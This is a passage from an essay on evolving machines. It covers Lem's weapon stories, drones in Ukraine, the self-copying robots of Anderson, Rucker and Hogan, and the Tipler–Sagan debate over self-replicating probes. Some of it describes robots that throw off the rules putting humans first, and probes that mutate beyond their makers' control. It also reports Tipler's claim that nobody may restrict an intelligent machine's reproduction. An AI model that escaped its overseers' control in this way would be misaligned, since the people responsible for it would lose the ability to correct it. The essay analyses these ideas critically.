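Zylinska argues in her introduction that the comparison between biological and technological evolution is more than an analogy, because Lem meant it to be of practical use. In his essay "Thirty Years Later", he described the book's main idea as a conviction that biology would become "an inspirational gold mine for future constructions". Engineers can borrow from biology whether or not cars evolve in the strict sense. Jarzębski suggests that evolution is a kind of narrative for Lem, because people can only cope with it by turning it into a story that makes some human sense. This fits the pages on zeppelins and radios, where Lem chooses examples that follow a plot of rise and decline. It fits the information farm less well, because Lem specifies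 what varies and what selects, so a reader can work out where the scheme would fail.

Lem had mixed feelings about the book. Brown quotes him admitting that he had not been "entirely sure" what he was trying to accomplish, and he was sad that it had gone unnoticed. (The full English translation did not appear until 2013.) But he told the critic Stanisław Bereś that it was the only one of his discursive books he was happy with. In "Thirty Years Later" he answered a critical review by the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski and pointed to new inventions, such as virtual reality goggles and gloves, that resembled those he had predicted. The goggles show that he could foresee a device, but because engineers designed them deliberately, they are not evidence that anyone can grow a machine without understanding it.

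## Lem on weapons that shrink and evolve

Golem XIV fails as a weapon because it is intelligent enough to lose interest in war. Ten years after Golem's first lecture, Lem described weapons that could never lose interest because they have no more brain than an ant. *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century* (Lem, 1983) reviews an imaginary military history dated 2105. Lem pretends to have borrowed a copy and explains that the safest way to hide its secrets is to publish them as science fiction. The review first appeared in German and came out in English in 1986. It is also titled "The Upside-Down Evolution" because the weapons in the book keep getting smaller, whereas life began with microscopic forms and later produced larger ones.

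### Why armies would shrink

Lem begins with the rising price of military aircraft. A First World War airplane cost about as much as a good car, a Second World War airplane cost as much as thirty cars, and he expected planes to cost a billion dollars each by 2000. At that rate, a superpower could afford only twenty to twenty-five new ones over the next eighty years. The B-2 stealth bomber fits this forecast well, since the United States built 21 of them at about two billion dollars each, including development. But fighter prices rose more slowly than he forecast, and Lockheed Martin has delivered more than a thousand F-35s.

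Huge weapons systems also break down because they have so many parts that at least one is probably faulty, just as a seed with a million instructions probably contains an error. Lem exaggerates when he calls failure certain, but even a likely failure is too great a risk for a nuclear arsenal.

Meanwhile, computing becomes almost free. In Lem's future, bacteria grow circuits smaller than a fly's eggs, and a handful of them costs no more than a handful of corn. Armies start to replace their crews when the falling price of machine control drops below the rising price of heavy weapons. But a computer can't do a bomber's job, so theprices to compare are that of a bomber and that of all the cheap devices needed to replace it.

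Soldiers are another problem. Young men in rich countries no longer want to die for their country, and atomic weapons make it suicidal to gather troops in one place. An army can spread its soldiers out, but it can't make them smaller. Lem points to the meteorite that wiped out the dinosaurs and, by his figures, left at least 700,000 of about 750,000 insect species alive. He concludes that the more destructive a force is, the smaller a system must be to survive it. Size can't have been the only thing that mattered, since crocodiles survived too. But he is right that a bomb can destroy an army gathered in one place, while it would only make a hole in a cloud of tiny machines.

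### Artificial instinct

Lem's future engineers stop trying to imitate the human brain and instead copy the nerves of insects. He calls the result artificial instinct, a set of built-in routines that carry out a task without understanding it. He claims that 97.8 percent of jobs require only a command of the situation, skill, care and enterprise, and that insects have all of these. One kind of wasp, for example, paralyzes a cricket, digs a burrow, leaves the cricket outside while she checks the burrow for damp and ants, then drags it in and lays an egg on it.

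The wasp is less in control than it looks. While a wasp was inside her burrow, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved her cricket a short distance away. She brought it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again, and she did this each of the roughly forty times he moved it. Wasps from another colony stopped repeating the inspection after two or three times. An enemy who learned a weapon's routine could exploit it in the same way. Lem also treats the fact that instinct appeared long before intelligence as proof that it is easier to produce. That doesn't follow for engineers, who had computers playing chess decades before they had a robot that could walk over rough ground as well as an ant.

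The better argument for instinct is that it makes soldiers obedient. A person in battle wants to survive, while a bee stings to defend the hive even though it dies. Lem's new soldiers are synthetic insects, which he calls synsects. They don't reproduce, so shirkers can't take over the swarm as they could in *The Invincible*.

Some microarmies advance like locusts, without contact with a commander. Others travel as separate particles and assemble themselves at the target. They get into gun barrels and engines, corrode the metal and set off the ammunition. In one of Lem's examples, a cloud of plutonium dust comes together over a city as an atomic bomb. This would probably fail, because the plutonium has to come together within millionths of a second. Otherwise stray neutrons start the chain reaction too early, and the heat blows the material apart before much of it has reacted.

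### Who does the selecting

Cost shapes weapons as it shapes cars, through what buyers choose. A defense ministry that can afford one bomber or a million synsects will order whichever it expects to give more for the money. Survivability matters because enemy missiles destroy anything large enough to aim at, but these losses change the next generation only if somebody stops ordering the designs that fail. At first people do this. Later, nonliving "microdesigners" invent the soldiers, test them in combat and send them to mass production. Like the underground factories that make Dick's claws, they create variation through directed redesign.

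The third force is deniability. If the victim's investigators recognize a device as a weapon, its owner can expect retaliation, but if they mistake its effects for bad weather, the owner can use it again. So the most successful weapons come to look like accidents. Rain eats through roofs, cattle fall ill and a hurricane wrecks a coast, and nobody can tell whether an enemy is responsible, partly because synsects can't be questioned like captured soldiers. Countries no longer declare war, so nobody can be sure of being at peace. A government can even stage an unconvincing "natural" disaster at home to blame a rival.

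Lem overlooks that a weapon whose effects look accidental is also hard for the attacker to evaluate. Suppose a coast has a hurricane one year in five, and a weapon doubles this to two years in five. The attacker would need about thirty years of records to be fairly sure that the weapon worked. Designers can't improve a weapon without measuring its effects, so the weapons that are hardest to trace should also evolve most slowly.

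Lem blames the whole development on fear that the other side will invent something first. He quotes the principle "If we don't do it, they will," which is nearly the same as the soldiers' excuse in "Second Variety". Treaties don't help, because new weapons appear faster than diplomats can agree to ban the old ones. Fear explains why the spending never stops, but not why the weapons shrink, since frightened governments also built enormous missiles. *Artificial Instinct*, an article on Lem's robots, counts the story among his criticisms of the human side of AI, which seems right because the machines in the story don't want anything.

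### The arms race on the Moon

In Lem's *Peace on Earth* (1994), a comic novel he wrote in the mid-1980s, the great powers send their weapons to the Moon, where computers in each nation's sector go on developing new ones. Nobody may visit or look. Under this "doctrine of ignorance", every government knows that its arsenal is improving but not how it compares with the others, so none can count on winning a war. To get its weapons back, a government must apply openly to the Lunar Agency, which warns everyone else. A 1994 review in Kirkus Reviews calls the intended outcome a "self-adjusting stalemate".

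The plan appeals mainly because it costs nothing to run. The narrator, the astronaut Ijon Tichy, remarks that a country can ruin itself on weapons without fighting a war. The New York Times Book Review quoted the line as prescient while people were arguing about who had foreseen the end of the Soviet Union.

Each sector has two large computers, called simulators, with factories around them. One designs a weapon, and the other looks for its weakness and designs something to beat it. The designs that survive this simulated contest go into production, and the real machines then fight each other inside the sector. A nation that lets the simulation run longer gets better weapons but has none in the meantime, so its programmers must decide in advance how long to wait.

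This mechanism is much clearer than the one in "Second Variety". The simulators supply variation, their memories provide heredity, and the simulated battles provide selection. It is less clear what the real battles contribute, since Lem doesn't say whether their results go back to the simulators. If they don't, the fighting only uses up machines. But Tichy also recalls that the machines can change themselves and multiply, in which case those that survive a battle could leave more copies.

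The director of the Lunar Agency hopes that the arms race will end with a weapon that nothing can beat, but he doubts that one exists. Tichy's third landing suggests why. Lizard-like robots attack a mirrored fortress, which deflects their lasers and melts them as they climb toward it. Then a spider as big as a shack shakes the fortress to pieces by making the ground vibrate. If a few lizards could pull down a spider, each design would beat one rival and lose to another, and no weapon would be best.

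The director adds that germs can't become too deadly, because a germ that kills all its hosts dies out, but that weapons have no such limit. This is true as long as the computers that design the weapons are safe. In the Japanese sector, Tichy finds a weapons computer several stories high that a robot has smashed from below, apparently after tunneling in from another sector. If robots can reach the computers, a program whose weapons provoke enough destruction may lose its own computer and all its designs.

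### How it reaches Earth

Tichy is a poor witness because a weapon on the Moon cut the connection between the halves of his brain. A neurologist later tells him that his reports mix truth with invention. Three later scouts had completely different experiences, and the neurologist suspects that what they saw on the Moon was staged for them. Experts disagree about what has evolved there. Some think that instinct has replaced intelligence. Lax-Gugliborc, who invented Tichy's last remote-controlled body, believes that evolution always leads to mind, and that a mind doesn't serve anyone unless it must.

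The best evidence is the powder of silicon polymers that Tichy brings back on his spacesuit and probably inhales some of. According to Kramer, an agent posing as a mad millionaire, the programs of the different sectors attacked and destroyed one another, and the wreckage saw "the birth of nonliving organisms". No nation's weapon won, and the powder that reached Earth was whatever could keep going after the weapons had wrecked each other. It was small and simple, like the surviving machines in *The Invincible*.

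Kramer thinks the powder is harmless and will remain so for centuries. By the end of the novel it has spread and disabled the world's computers, which brings a kind of peace. The powder reached Earth without an invasion, because the Agency sent Tichy to find out whether the Moon was dangerous and he carried the powder home on his clothes. Lem is less convincing on how it could thrive on Earth. The generals had worried that weapons adapted to the Moon might not work on Earth, and dust that evolved in a vacuum would also have to cope with air and water.

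### The drones of 2025 and 2026

Weapon costs have developed much as Lem expected. In Ukraine in 2025, a small attack drone cost about 500 dollars and a modern tank several million. Even if only one drone in a hundred disables a tank, the attacker spends about 50,000 dollars per tank. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million of these drones that year. In June 2025 it attacked Russian bomber bases, one of them in Siberia, with 117 drones that its agents had smuggled near the bases in trucks. The front line did not protect those bombers, which fits Lem's prediction that small weapons would make it irrelevant.

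Lem was also right that weapons would become more independent as their links to commanders failed, though the cause was radio jamming, not atomic explosions. Some drones trail miles of optical fiber to avoid jamming, and others steer themselves over the last stretch to a target a person has chosen. Swarms are still small. By September 2025, Ukrainian forces had used Swarmer's software in more than a hundred attacks, typically with three drones at a time.

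The drones have not shrunk to the size of insects. Robohub, a robotics site, notes that Lem "hand waves" over power and communication, and a very small drone cannot carry much of a battery or enough explosive to damage a tank. A Chinese military university showed a mosquito-sized drone on television in June 2025, but only as a prototype for scouting. People have not left the battlefield either. Soldiers in Ukraine still hold positions, often in groups of two or three, because larger groups attract drones.

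Deniability has mattered most away from the fighting. In September 2025, reports of drones closed Copenhagen Airport for several hours, and the Danish government couldn't say publicly who had sent them. Over the following weeks, people across Europe reported many more drones, some of which turned out to be ordinary aircraft or stars. This resembles Lem's world, where investigators can't tell an attack from a coincidence, although the doubt in Europe was about flying objects rather than the weather.

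People still select the designs. Ukrainian units earn points for strikes they can prove on video and exchange them for drones they choose from an online market, so models that work well at the front get more orders. Designs also spread by imitation, even between enemies. Russia builds its own version of Iran's Shahed drone, and the United States developed a cheap copy that it first used in combat in 2026, against Iran.

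The drones in these wars do not build other drones. They need motors, magnets, batteries and chips from factories far from the front, whereas Dneprov's crabs needed only ingots, sand and sunlight. An attack drone that succeeds usually blows itself up, and its success affects later drones only if somebody hears about it and orders more.

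## Robots that evolve by copying errors: Anderson, Rucker and Hogan

In three works of science fiction from 1962 to 1983, machines copy themselves imperfectly, and a few of the errors spread because they help the machines. Nobody has to order new machines, as somebody must with drones, and there is no hidden designer like the one in "Second Variety". Dneprov's crabs had twenty days to evolve this way, while the machines in Poul Anderson's "Epilogue" have three billion years and those in James P. Hogan's *Code of the Lifemaker* have about a million. Rudy Rucker gives the robots in *Software* only twenty-five years, so he has to speed up their evolution.

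### Rafts that stopped coming ashore

In "Epilogue" (1962), which Anderson reprinted in *Explorations*, fifty couples flee Earth before a nuclear war, and a faulty engine sends them three billion years into the future. Three of them land for a last look. The air contains no free oxygen, and metal structures with black plates turned to the sun cover the hills like a forest. A six-legged thing is grinding up a strut and eating it. Then a nine-foot robot, whom Anderson calls Zero, ties them up and carries them to his cave.

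There the biologist Darkington and his companion Frederika work out what must have happened, though Darkington stresses that they are guessing. Before the war, industry used sea rafts, which were motorized, solar-powered boxes that extracted minerals from seawater and delivered them to depots on shore. Each raft carried electronic templates of its whole design, which controlled machinery that made spare parts and assembled complete new rafts. The first raft cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the rest cost nothing. After all life had died out, the rafts kept bringing cargoes to crumbling docks.

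The templates serve the same purpose as von Neumann's chain of girders, so radiation that alters a raft's template affects every raft that raft builds afterward. Darkington supposes that most of the altered rafts were badly designed and sank. Some did better than the originals because they no longer went to shore, where a raft might wait decades for someone to unload it. Later a raft appeared that could take metal from other rafts, and over hundreds of millions of years the rafts' descendants spread onto the land.

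The first of these improvements is the easiest to believe because it only requires something to break. An error that disables the instruction to go ashore makes the raft useless to its owners. But if a raft needs a year to fill its hold and then waits twenty years at the dock, one that stays at sea has about twenty times as long to gather metal and build copies. Random damage destroys abilities far more often than it creates them, so evolution by accident can start quickly if the machines have abilities that serve only their builders.

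Taking metal from other rafts requires a new ability, but their wiring is a much richer source of copper than seawater. A tonne of seawater contains more than a kilogram of magnesium, but extracting a kilogram of copper would take several million tonnes.

The novelist S. M. Stirling, commenting on the blog Poul Anderson Appreciation (2024), objects that the rafts would need full reproductive ability. Frederika says they had it, but she also says each raft collected whichever mineral its makers had designed it for. A raft that gathered only magnesium couldn't build a solar battery. Anderson's account works only if each raft could get everything it needed from the sea. If the rafts picked up the missing materials on shore, the first one that stayed at sea would have had no descendants.

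The source of the errors is also a problem. Darkington thinks the radioactivity disappeared within a few centuries, so fallout could have started the process but not kept it going. Cosmic rays and worn copying machinery could have caused later errors, though Anderson doesn't offer either explanation.

According to Poul Anderson Appreciation (2013), Anderson traced the rafts to a suggestion by von Neumann in *Scientific American* in an introduction from 2002. He may have been thinking of a 1956 article in the magazine by the mathematician Edward F. Moore, who built on von Neumann's theory and proposed self-copying machines that people could harvest like a crop.

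*How Robotic Evolution Began* (Poul Anderson's Cosmic Environments, 2014) describes the result as plants and animals made of metal. Stationary machines dissolve ores in acid, make alloys and store energy from the sun, and mobile machines eat them and each other. The mobile machines can also use what they catch as spare parts. When Zero loses a forearm, his mate, One, replaces it with a forearm from the unfinished child inside her. Darkington thinks this is possible because engineers in his century built machines from interchangeable units, and the machines' descendants inherited that design. Selection would help to preserve it, since a machine with an unusual elbow could still eat its neighbors but couldn't use their arms as replacements.

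One and Zero conceive a child by letting the electrical patterns of their bodies mix. This is recombination, which makes a new set of instructions from parts of two old ones. Anderson does not explain how it could have arisen among rafts that copied themselves without partners. Darkington says only that one form has probably come to specialize in reproduction and the other in strength and agility.

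### Ten months to build a successor

In Rucker's novel *Software* (1982), the robots' evolution is planned. The novel, which Rucker (2010) later republished with its sequel *Wetware* (1988), is set in 2020. According to Rucker's timeline in *Notes for FREEWARE*, the scientist Cobb Anderson had about a dozen robots set free on the Moon in 1995. Their descendants, the boppers, have built a city there.

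Cobb wanted intelligent robots but didn't think anyone could simply write the program for them. The essay *Software: A.I.* describes his assumption that blind evolution will find more elegant solutions than a human programmer could. Rucker, a mathematician, made a stricter argument in his non-fiction book *Infinity and the Mind*, published the same year as the novel. It relies on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent program for proving truths of arithmetic misses some of them. Suppose a woman's mathematical reasoning is equivalent to a program, and she can read the program and see that it never makes a mistake. Then she can also see the truth of a statement that the program cannot prove, so she and the program aren't equivalent after all. Therefore nobody can fully understand a program equal to their own mind. Such a program may still exist, though, and evolution could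 produce it without understanding it.

The argument is weaker than Cobb needs. It shows that a programmer couldn't be certain such a program was sound, but not that a programmer couldn't write one, and programmers routinely release software without being certain it is sound. But the argument does explain why evolution is attractive, and Lem's black boxes were attractive for the same reason.

According to the essay, Cobb started the process by limiting the boppers' lifespans, making parts of their circuitry scarce, letting two or more boppers merge their programs, and adding a source of mutation. Each bopper's body lasts ten months, and the bopper dies with it unless it has built a scion, a new body to receive its software. Without this rule, a successful bopper could go on unchanged for centuries. Building a scion takes chips, and a digging robot called Wagstaff complains about how much ore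 he has to dig up to get a hundred of them from GAX, one of the large boppers.

The boppers also plug into a shared machine called the One, which wipes or scrambles part of their memory so that they will replace old solutions with better ones. After one session, Ralph Numbers, the oldest and most famous bopper, can't remember how he climbed down into the crater where he is standing. In *Gnarly Rantings about the Hacker and the Ants*, Rucker (1996) describes scion-building robots whose programs also change when cosmic rays flip random bits. He considers sex even more important for diversity. Two robots pool the parts they have saved and build a shared scion, which runs on a mixture of their programs.

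All this supplies variation and heredity, but selection acts unevenly. If every bopper built exactly one scion and one in ten failed, fewer than five percent of them would be left after thirty rounds. Some boppers must therefore build more than one, and their programs spread. Ralph's programs face little selection, because he is so famous that he doesn't have to scramble for chips, and his friend Vulcan records his memory before he goes to meet Wagstaff. The meeting is a trap, as Vulcan had predicted. The diggers shoot away the parasol that keeps Ralph cool, and he melts. Vulcan can then rebuild Ralph with the same tendency to fall for traps, but without what he has just learned about the diggers.

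Evolution by copying errors would also be too slow. Ralph first defied his human makers in 2001, six years after his release, when he had gone through about seven bodies. The better gripper needed 142 cycles to spread to half the machines, so seven rounds of accident and selection among a few robots would accomplish very little. Rucker gets around this in two ways. A scion inherits its parent's memories, so whatever a bopper learns in ten months is not lost. And once Ralph had found out how to drop the rules that put humans first, he taught the other boppers to do it, so the most important change in their species' history spread without some boppers having to leave more offspring than others.

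### When the big boppers absorb the small ones

By 2020 the large boppers have begun to take over the small ones. The encyclopedia entry *Software (novel)* describes a civil war between the two groups, in which the large boppers want to merge all robot minds into their own processors. They are also collecting human minds, by a method that destroys the brain, and have invited Cobb to the Moon with a promise of immortality. Wagstaff intends to tear the large boppers apart.

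Ralph defends them. "Struggle, and struggle alone has driven the boppers forward," he tells Wagstaff. Yet he is tempted when MEX, another large bopper, offers to absorb him, because inside MEX he would be perfectly safe and would no longer need to find chips or build a scion. The choice is reasonable for Ralph, but it would end the process that produced him. A thousand small boppers try a thousand variants every ten months, whereas ten big ones try ten. A big bopper could hold many minds and compare them, but it would then decide which to keep, so boppers would again have a breeder.

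Selection also gives a bopper a reason to get rid of Cobb's rule, because a bopper that could keep its old body would have more time and more chips for building scions. Boppers have been able to reprogram themselves since Ralph's revolt, so the ten-month limit lasts only as long as the other boppers enforce it.

In *Wetware* the boppers turn to biology and create Manchile, a man whose DNA carries bopper software and who grows up very quickly. His children are meant to do the same, which, according to the encyclopedia entry *Wetware (novel)*, would produce a race of "meatbops" at an exponential rate. A human company retaliates with chipmold, an engineered organism that kills the boppers despite the diversity of their programs, because all the programs run on chips. The mold also infects the boppers' flickercladding, a smart plastic skin, and turns it into a new intelligent species, the moldies.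 This is an accident, but the moldies are roughly the mixture of machine and organism that one of the boppers had hoped for.

### A factory without its blueprints

Hogan, an English novelist who had worked in computer sales, goes through the steps more carefully than Anderson or Rucker in the opening of *Code of the Lifemaker* (1983), available separately from Baen Books as *Prologue*. About a million years ago, an alien civilization sends out an unmanned ship, the searcher, to find worlds rich in metal. On each one it builds a computer-run factory, which makes robots that build more factories. All goes well on the first planet, where the factories work from master files, so a faulty robot goes to the repair shop and its faults aren't copied into new robots.

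On the way to its next target, the searcher passes through radiation from a supernova that wipes or alters many of its programs. It drifts for a hundred thousand years and lands on Titan, Saturn's largest moon, where metal is hard to reach. The programs that would have rejected the site no longer work, but those that build factories still more or less work.

A misdirected file then changes how heredity works. When the factory requests its robot designs, the ship sends them through the factory to the robots outside and erases its own copies. The plans for a "Fred-type" robot now exist only in the Freds themselves, and no Fred has enough memory to hold them all. To make more Freds, the factory's Supervisor program has to collect pieces from many robots and fit them together, and another fault makes it erase the complete plan after each batch. A design on Titan therefore lasts only if robots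 that carry it are still working when the factory next needs it, whereas in "Second Variety" the designs stayed in the factory, where a claw's success couldn't affect them.

The Supervisor can learn, and it soon notices that some pairs of Freds have the complete plan between them. This is plausible, because if the plan has ten blocks and each Fred has received five of them at random, a hundred Freds will include about twenty such pairs. From then on the Supervisor uses only these pairs and copies their programs into the new robots, so each Fred starts out with half of a plan and needs a partner with the other half. With ten versions of each half in circulation, the factory can build a hundred different Freds, and a good change in one half can be passed on without a bad one in the other.

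Copying errors create new versions by omitting or repeating stretches of code. Many of the resulting robots fall over during testing, and the factory breaks them up for parts. Others work but lack a usable half of the plan, so they leave no descendants. A few inherit a piece of the ship's software that requests more robots of their type from the factory, raising the urgency of the request until the factory builds them. These robots fill the production list and crowd out everything else.

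This first round of selection doesn't favor useful robots. A Fred that asks persistently leaves more copies than one that digs well, and a factory full of such Freds may get no metal. Competition between factories corrects this. Factory Nineteen, far out on an ice field, runs out of materials and stops. The survivors have a good site and a balanced mix of surveyors, collectors and scavengers. The same conflict threatened the swarm in *The Invincible*, where flies that avoided fighting could multiply at the swarm's expense. Hogan's factories are better protected against it, because each depends on its own robots, and the most successful have guards that attack strangers.

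When the scrap runs out, the machines start taking each other apart for material. Some scavengers have a faulty ability to tell a wreck from a working robot, and these become predators. Many of their victims don't react and soon die out, while others come to fight or run. In Factory Fifty's robots, the fault is so severe that they dismantle the factory itself at one end and deliver the pieces to the other.

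As in "Epilogue", some of the useful changes are breakdowns. Factory Seventy-three has no radio, so its robots have to carry data home and exchange it through a cable. This lets them forage far outside radio range, and they develop fast reflexes because they can't wait for instructions from a central computer.

### How the robots come to mate

After the loss of radio, a robot must walk back to its factory to reproduce. It delivers its half of the plan, which the Supervisor has to store until a robot with the other half arrives. If the Supervisor is busy, it may delete the file, which wastes the trip. The robots keep coming anyway because, in Hogan's words, "there could be descendants only of ancestors who left descendants."

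Then some mutants start delivering their halves to other robots of the same type. The receiving robot has too little memory for a whole plan, so the new code overwrites some of its own. If the robot loses entire programs, it usually dies. If it loses a little of many programs instead, it becomes slower and clumsier but can bring a complete plan to the factory, which then restores what it has lost. A receiver's chances improve if its partner stays nearby and protects it, so selection favors partners that stay and receivers that choose them. By the end of the prologue, the robots have two sexes and courtship displays.

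The new method also produces more variation. Supervisors combined plans only within their own factory and by the aliens' rules, neither of which limits robots that meet out on the ice. Most of the offspring don't work and the factories scrap them, but some of the rest have designs that no Supervisor would have tried.

The weak point is that the Supervisor never starts saving the plan, even though it can find matching pairs and routinely stores other kinds of data. With so many factories copying the software imperfectly, one of them might well regain the missing instruction. That factory would scrap far fewer robots and could grow faster than its neighbors, until conditions changed and the model it kept building was out of date. The story works only if this never happens, or if conditions on Titan change often enough to ruin every factory that regains the instruction. In the sequel, *The Immortality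 Option*, Hogan thanks Hans Moravec for his thoughts on where minds and machines are leading.

### When most copies don't work

Anderson and Hogan both accept that most copying errors produce machines that don't work. A population can still survive if its members build enough copies. If nine copies out of ten fail, each machine has to build ten, on average, to replace itself. Taylor and Dorin make a related point about factories in remote places, where any single machine's reliability matters less if it can copy itself before it breaks down. The rate of copying errors later became an issue in the dispute over self-replicating space probes.

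Anderson's rafts can withstand heavy losses because they last a long time and get their energy without effort. When a raft sinks, its metal is lost, but its parent is unharmed and can build another. The rafts can also cope with ordinary damage and make their own spare parts, so a small defect need not be fatal.

In Hogan's story a failed robot wastes even less, because the factory tests each robot and reuses the parts. Hogan also keeps most errors away from the machinery of reproduction. A Fred's plan corresponds to D, the extra equipment in von Neumann's scheme, and the factory corresponds to A, B and C. A mistake in the plan therefore spoils a Fred but not the factory's ability to build the next one. Repeated stretches of code are also fairly safe errors, because the original keeps working while the copy changes. Many new genes in living things have arisen this way. The factories' own programs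 are more vulnerable, and a failed factory is a much larger loss. Here Hogan relies on the aliens, who expected breakdowns and provided repair teams, troubleshooting programs and the cable.

Rucker's boppers could not survive such losses. They have only ten months to collect the chips for a scion, and if nine scions out of ten failed, a founding group of a dozen would be down to one after a single round. Rucker avoids this by having the boppers mend the damage. The One makes gaps in a bopper's memory, and the bopper fills them by thinking. When two boppers build a shared scion, they combine programs that already work. Both methods reduce failures, but the first requires a robot that can already solve problems. Cobb must therefore have written a good deal of intelligence into the first boppers before they could evolve more.

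## Self-replicating space probes: the dispute between Tipler and Sagan

In 1983, when Hogan published his novel about a damaged alien ship that lands on Titan, scientists were arguing about why no such ship had been found in the solar system. Tipler argued that nobody else in the galaxy exists to build one. Sagan argued that other civilizations may exist but choose not to build machines that copy themselves from star to star, because the machines would change and escape control.

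In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) credit the first proposal for self-replicating space probes in the scientific literature to Michael Arbib, a computer scientist who in 1974 imagined machines that copy themselves at regular distances from home. In the same passage, Arbib asked, "What if they start to mutate?" The physicist Frank Tipler called them von Neumann probes in the 1980 paper that started the dispute, but Freitas and Merkle find no evidence that von Neumann ever described sending self-copying machines to the stars.

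### A galaxy that should be full of probes

Tipler built on the work of the astrophysicist Michael Hart, who argued in 1975 that an older civilization would have had ample time to reach Earth. *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), an article on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, gives Hart's estimate that spreading through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light would take 650,000 to 2 million years. Tipler replaced the travelers with machines. In a passage that Taylor and Dorin quote in *More Recent Developments*, he argued that any species trying to communicate between the stars would "eventually develop a self-replicating universal constructor". The species would send one to a nearby star, where the probe would mine asteroids and comets, build copies of itself and launch them toward other stars. The species would pay only for the first probe and could update the rest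 by radio. Since no probe has arrived here, Tipler concluded that no such species has ever existed in the galaxy.

He gave some of his figures in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of letters and replies in *Physics Today* (1982). The probe would carry 1,000 tons, cost between 3 and 30 billion dollars, and travel at 30 kilometers per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, a journey of five light years takes 50,000 years, far longer than copying the probe. One example in Barrow and Tipler's *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) allows at most a century for copying, and a design that Robert Freitas published in 1980 starts from a 443-ton "seed" factory that doubles in 53.7 years.

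Tipler estimated that probes could spread across the whole galaxy in "less than 300 million years", as quoted in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*. Crossing 100,000 light years in that time requires a speed of about 100 kilometers per second, which the astronomer Frank Drake attributes to Tipler in a letter to *Physics Today*. At 30 kilometers per second, the crossing would take a billion years. The difference hardly matters, because the galaxy is more than ten billion years old. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, cites an estimate that stars in the galaxy's habitable zone are on average 1.8 billion years older than the Sun.

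The weaker premise is that no probe is in the solar system. Carl Sagan, the astronomer who became Tipler's main opponent, replied that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Barrow and Tipler answered that the absence of aliens from the solar system is itself an observation, but the search has not been very thorough. A spacecraft has visited Ceres and Vesta, the two largest bodies in the asteroid belt, and found no machinery. Ellery notes, however, that there are around 10,000 carbon-rich asteroids, and that spotting a human-sized object on them would take images with a resolution of ten centimeters.

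How easily we would notice a probe depends on its purpose. Barrow and Tipler point out that a probe sent to make contact could put a Coca-Cola sign a thousand miles across into orbit, which nobody would overlook. A probe sent only to observe might be sitting unnoticed on a small asteroid. Freitas argued in 1983 that the observations rule out only civilizations whose technology spreads like a cancer.

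### Sagan and Newman's reply

In "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence" (1983), Sagan and William Newman didn't dispute that a civilization could fill the galaxy quickly. According to Barrow and Tipler, Newman and Sagan's own model gave a colonization time of about 100 million years, because the faster ships they assumed offset the delay of filling each system before moving on.

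According to Centauri Dreams, they calculated that von Neumann probes that never stopped copying themselves should by now have consumed a huge fraction of the galaxy's raw materials, though they assumed a much higher rate of copying than Tipler did. A 1,000-ton machine that keeps doubling would outweigh all the stars in the galaxy after about 117 doublings. At 53.7 years each, this would take 6,300 years, which is impossible because even light needs 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Travel time limits how fast the machines can spread between stars, but not how fast they can multiply around one star. Freitas's seed, if it kept doubling, would use up the asteroid belt after 52 doublings, or about 2,800 years.

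Tipler's probes would make a few copies of themselves and leave the rest of the asteroid belt alone. This limit benefits only the builders, so a copying error could remove it, just as Anderson's rafts lost the instruction that sent them to shore. The altered probe would then make more copies than its neighbors. Sagan and Newman thought such probes could destroy their builders, and concluded that any civilization able to make them would choose not to.

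The novelist and physicist Gregory Benford had made much the same case in his letter to *Physics Today*. He expected cosmic rays to steadily alter the machines until some competed with their makers for raw materials or returned to attack them. Other correspondents doubted that anyone would pay for such probes. Michael Gerver, a fusion researcher, noted how hard it is to get people to spend 30 billion dollars on projects that pay off in ten or twenty years, let alone ten thousand.

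All these arguments have to hold for every civilization, because Tipler needs only one exception. If each civilization has a 99 percent chance of refraining, and ten of them arise, there is a 90 percent chance that all ten refrain. With a thousand, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. Prudence therefore explains the silence best if the galaxy has few civilizations, but Sagan believed it had many. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, adds that civilizations aren't unified, and that with advanced enough technology a handful of people could launch a probe illegally.

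One cautious civilization could also stop the others' probes, and Tipler says Sagan expected something like this. But to catch a 1,000-ton machine at any of 100 billion stars, a police force would have to be nearly everywhere. It would probably consist of self-copying machines, some of which should be in our solar system.

### Tipler on losing control

Barrow and Tipler admit that no copying is perfect, and that a copy might lose the program that controls it and act independently. They suggest building the control program so thoroughly into the rest of the probe that a probe without it couldn't reproduce. In von Neumann's terms, this moves control from the extra equipment D into the copying machinery. This protects well against losing the program but less well against small changes to it. If the program says to stop after four copies, a single flipped bit can turn the four into more than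 four million without impairing the copying machinery.

They also suggest that the probes could found colonies of their makers, who would destroy any probe that got out of control. The colonists must be more intelligent than the probes to do this, and the same chapter says an autonomous probe needs a computer with human-level intelligence.

They think the makers most likely wouldn't mind, because an advanced probe would be an intelligent being and an heir to its makers' civilization. In a letter to The New York Review of Books (1986), Tipler wrote that an intelligent machine is a person, and that nobody may restrict its reproduction. This position gives up on controlling the probes and ignores any other species they might meet. But it doesn't weaken his main argument, because a probe that has escaped its makers' control and still copies itself should also have reached the solar system by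 now. Mutation can explain why none is here only if fear of it deterred every potential builder, or if it destroyed the probes that were launched.

### How often a copy would go wrong

Suppose a probe's instructions contain 10¹⁰ bits, about 1.25 gigabytes, and the copier gets one bit in 10¹² wrong. About 1 percent of copies then contain at least one error. The chance that a line of descent stays unchanged for 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Crossing the galaxy in hops of five light years takes up to 20,000 generations, so practically no lineage would arrive with its original instructions.

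These figures include errors that have no effect and errors that disable the probe. If every error were fatal, all the working probes would still have the original instructions, and the fleet would only lose 1 percent of its copies in each generation. The dangerous errors are the rare ones that leave the probe able to copy itself but damage something else, such as the rule for stopping.

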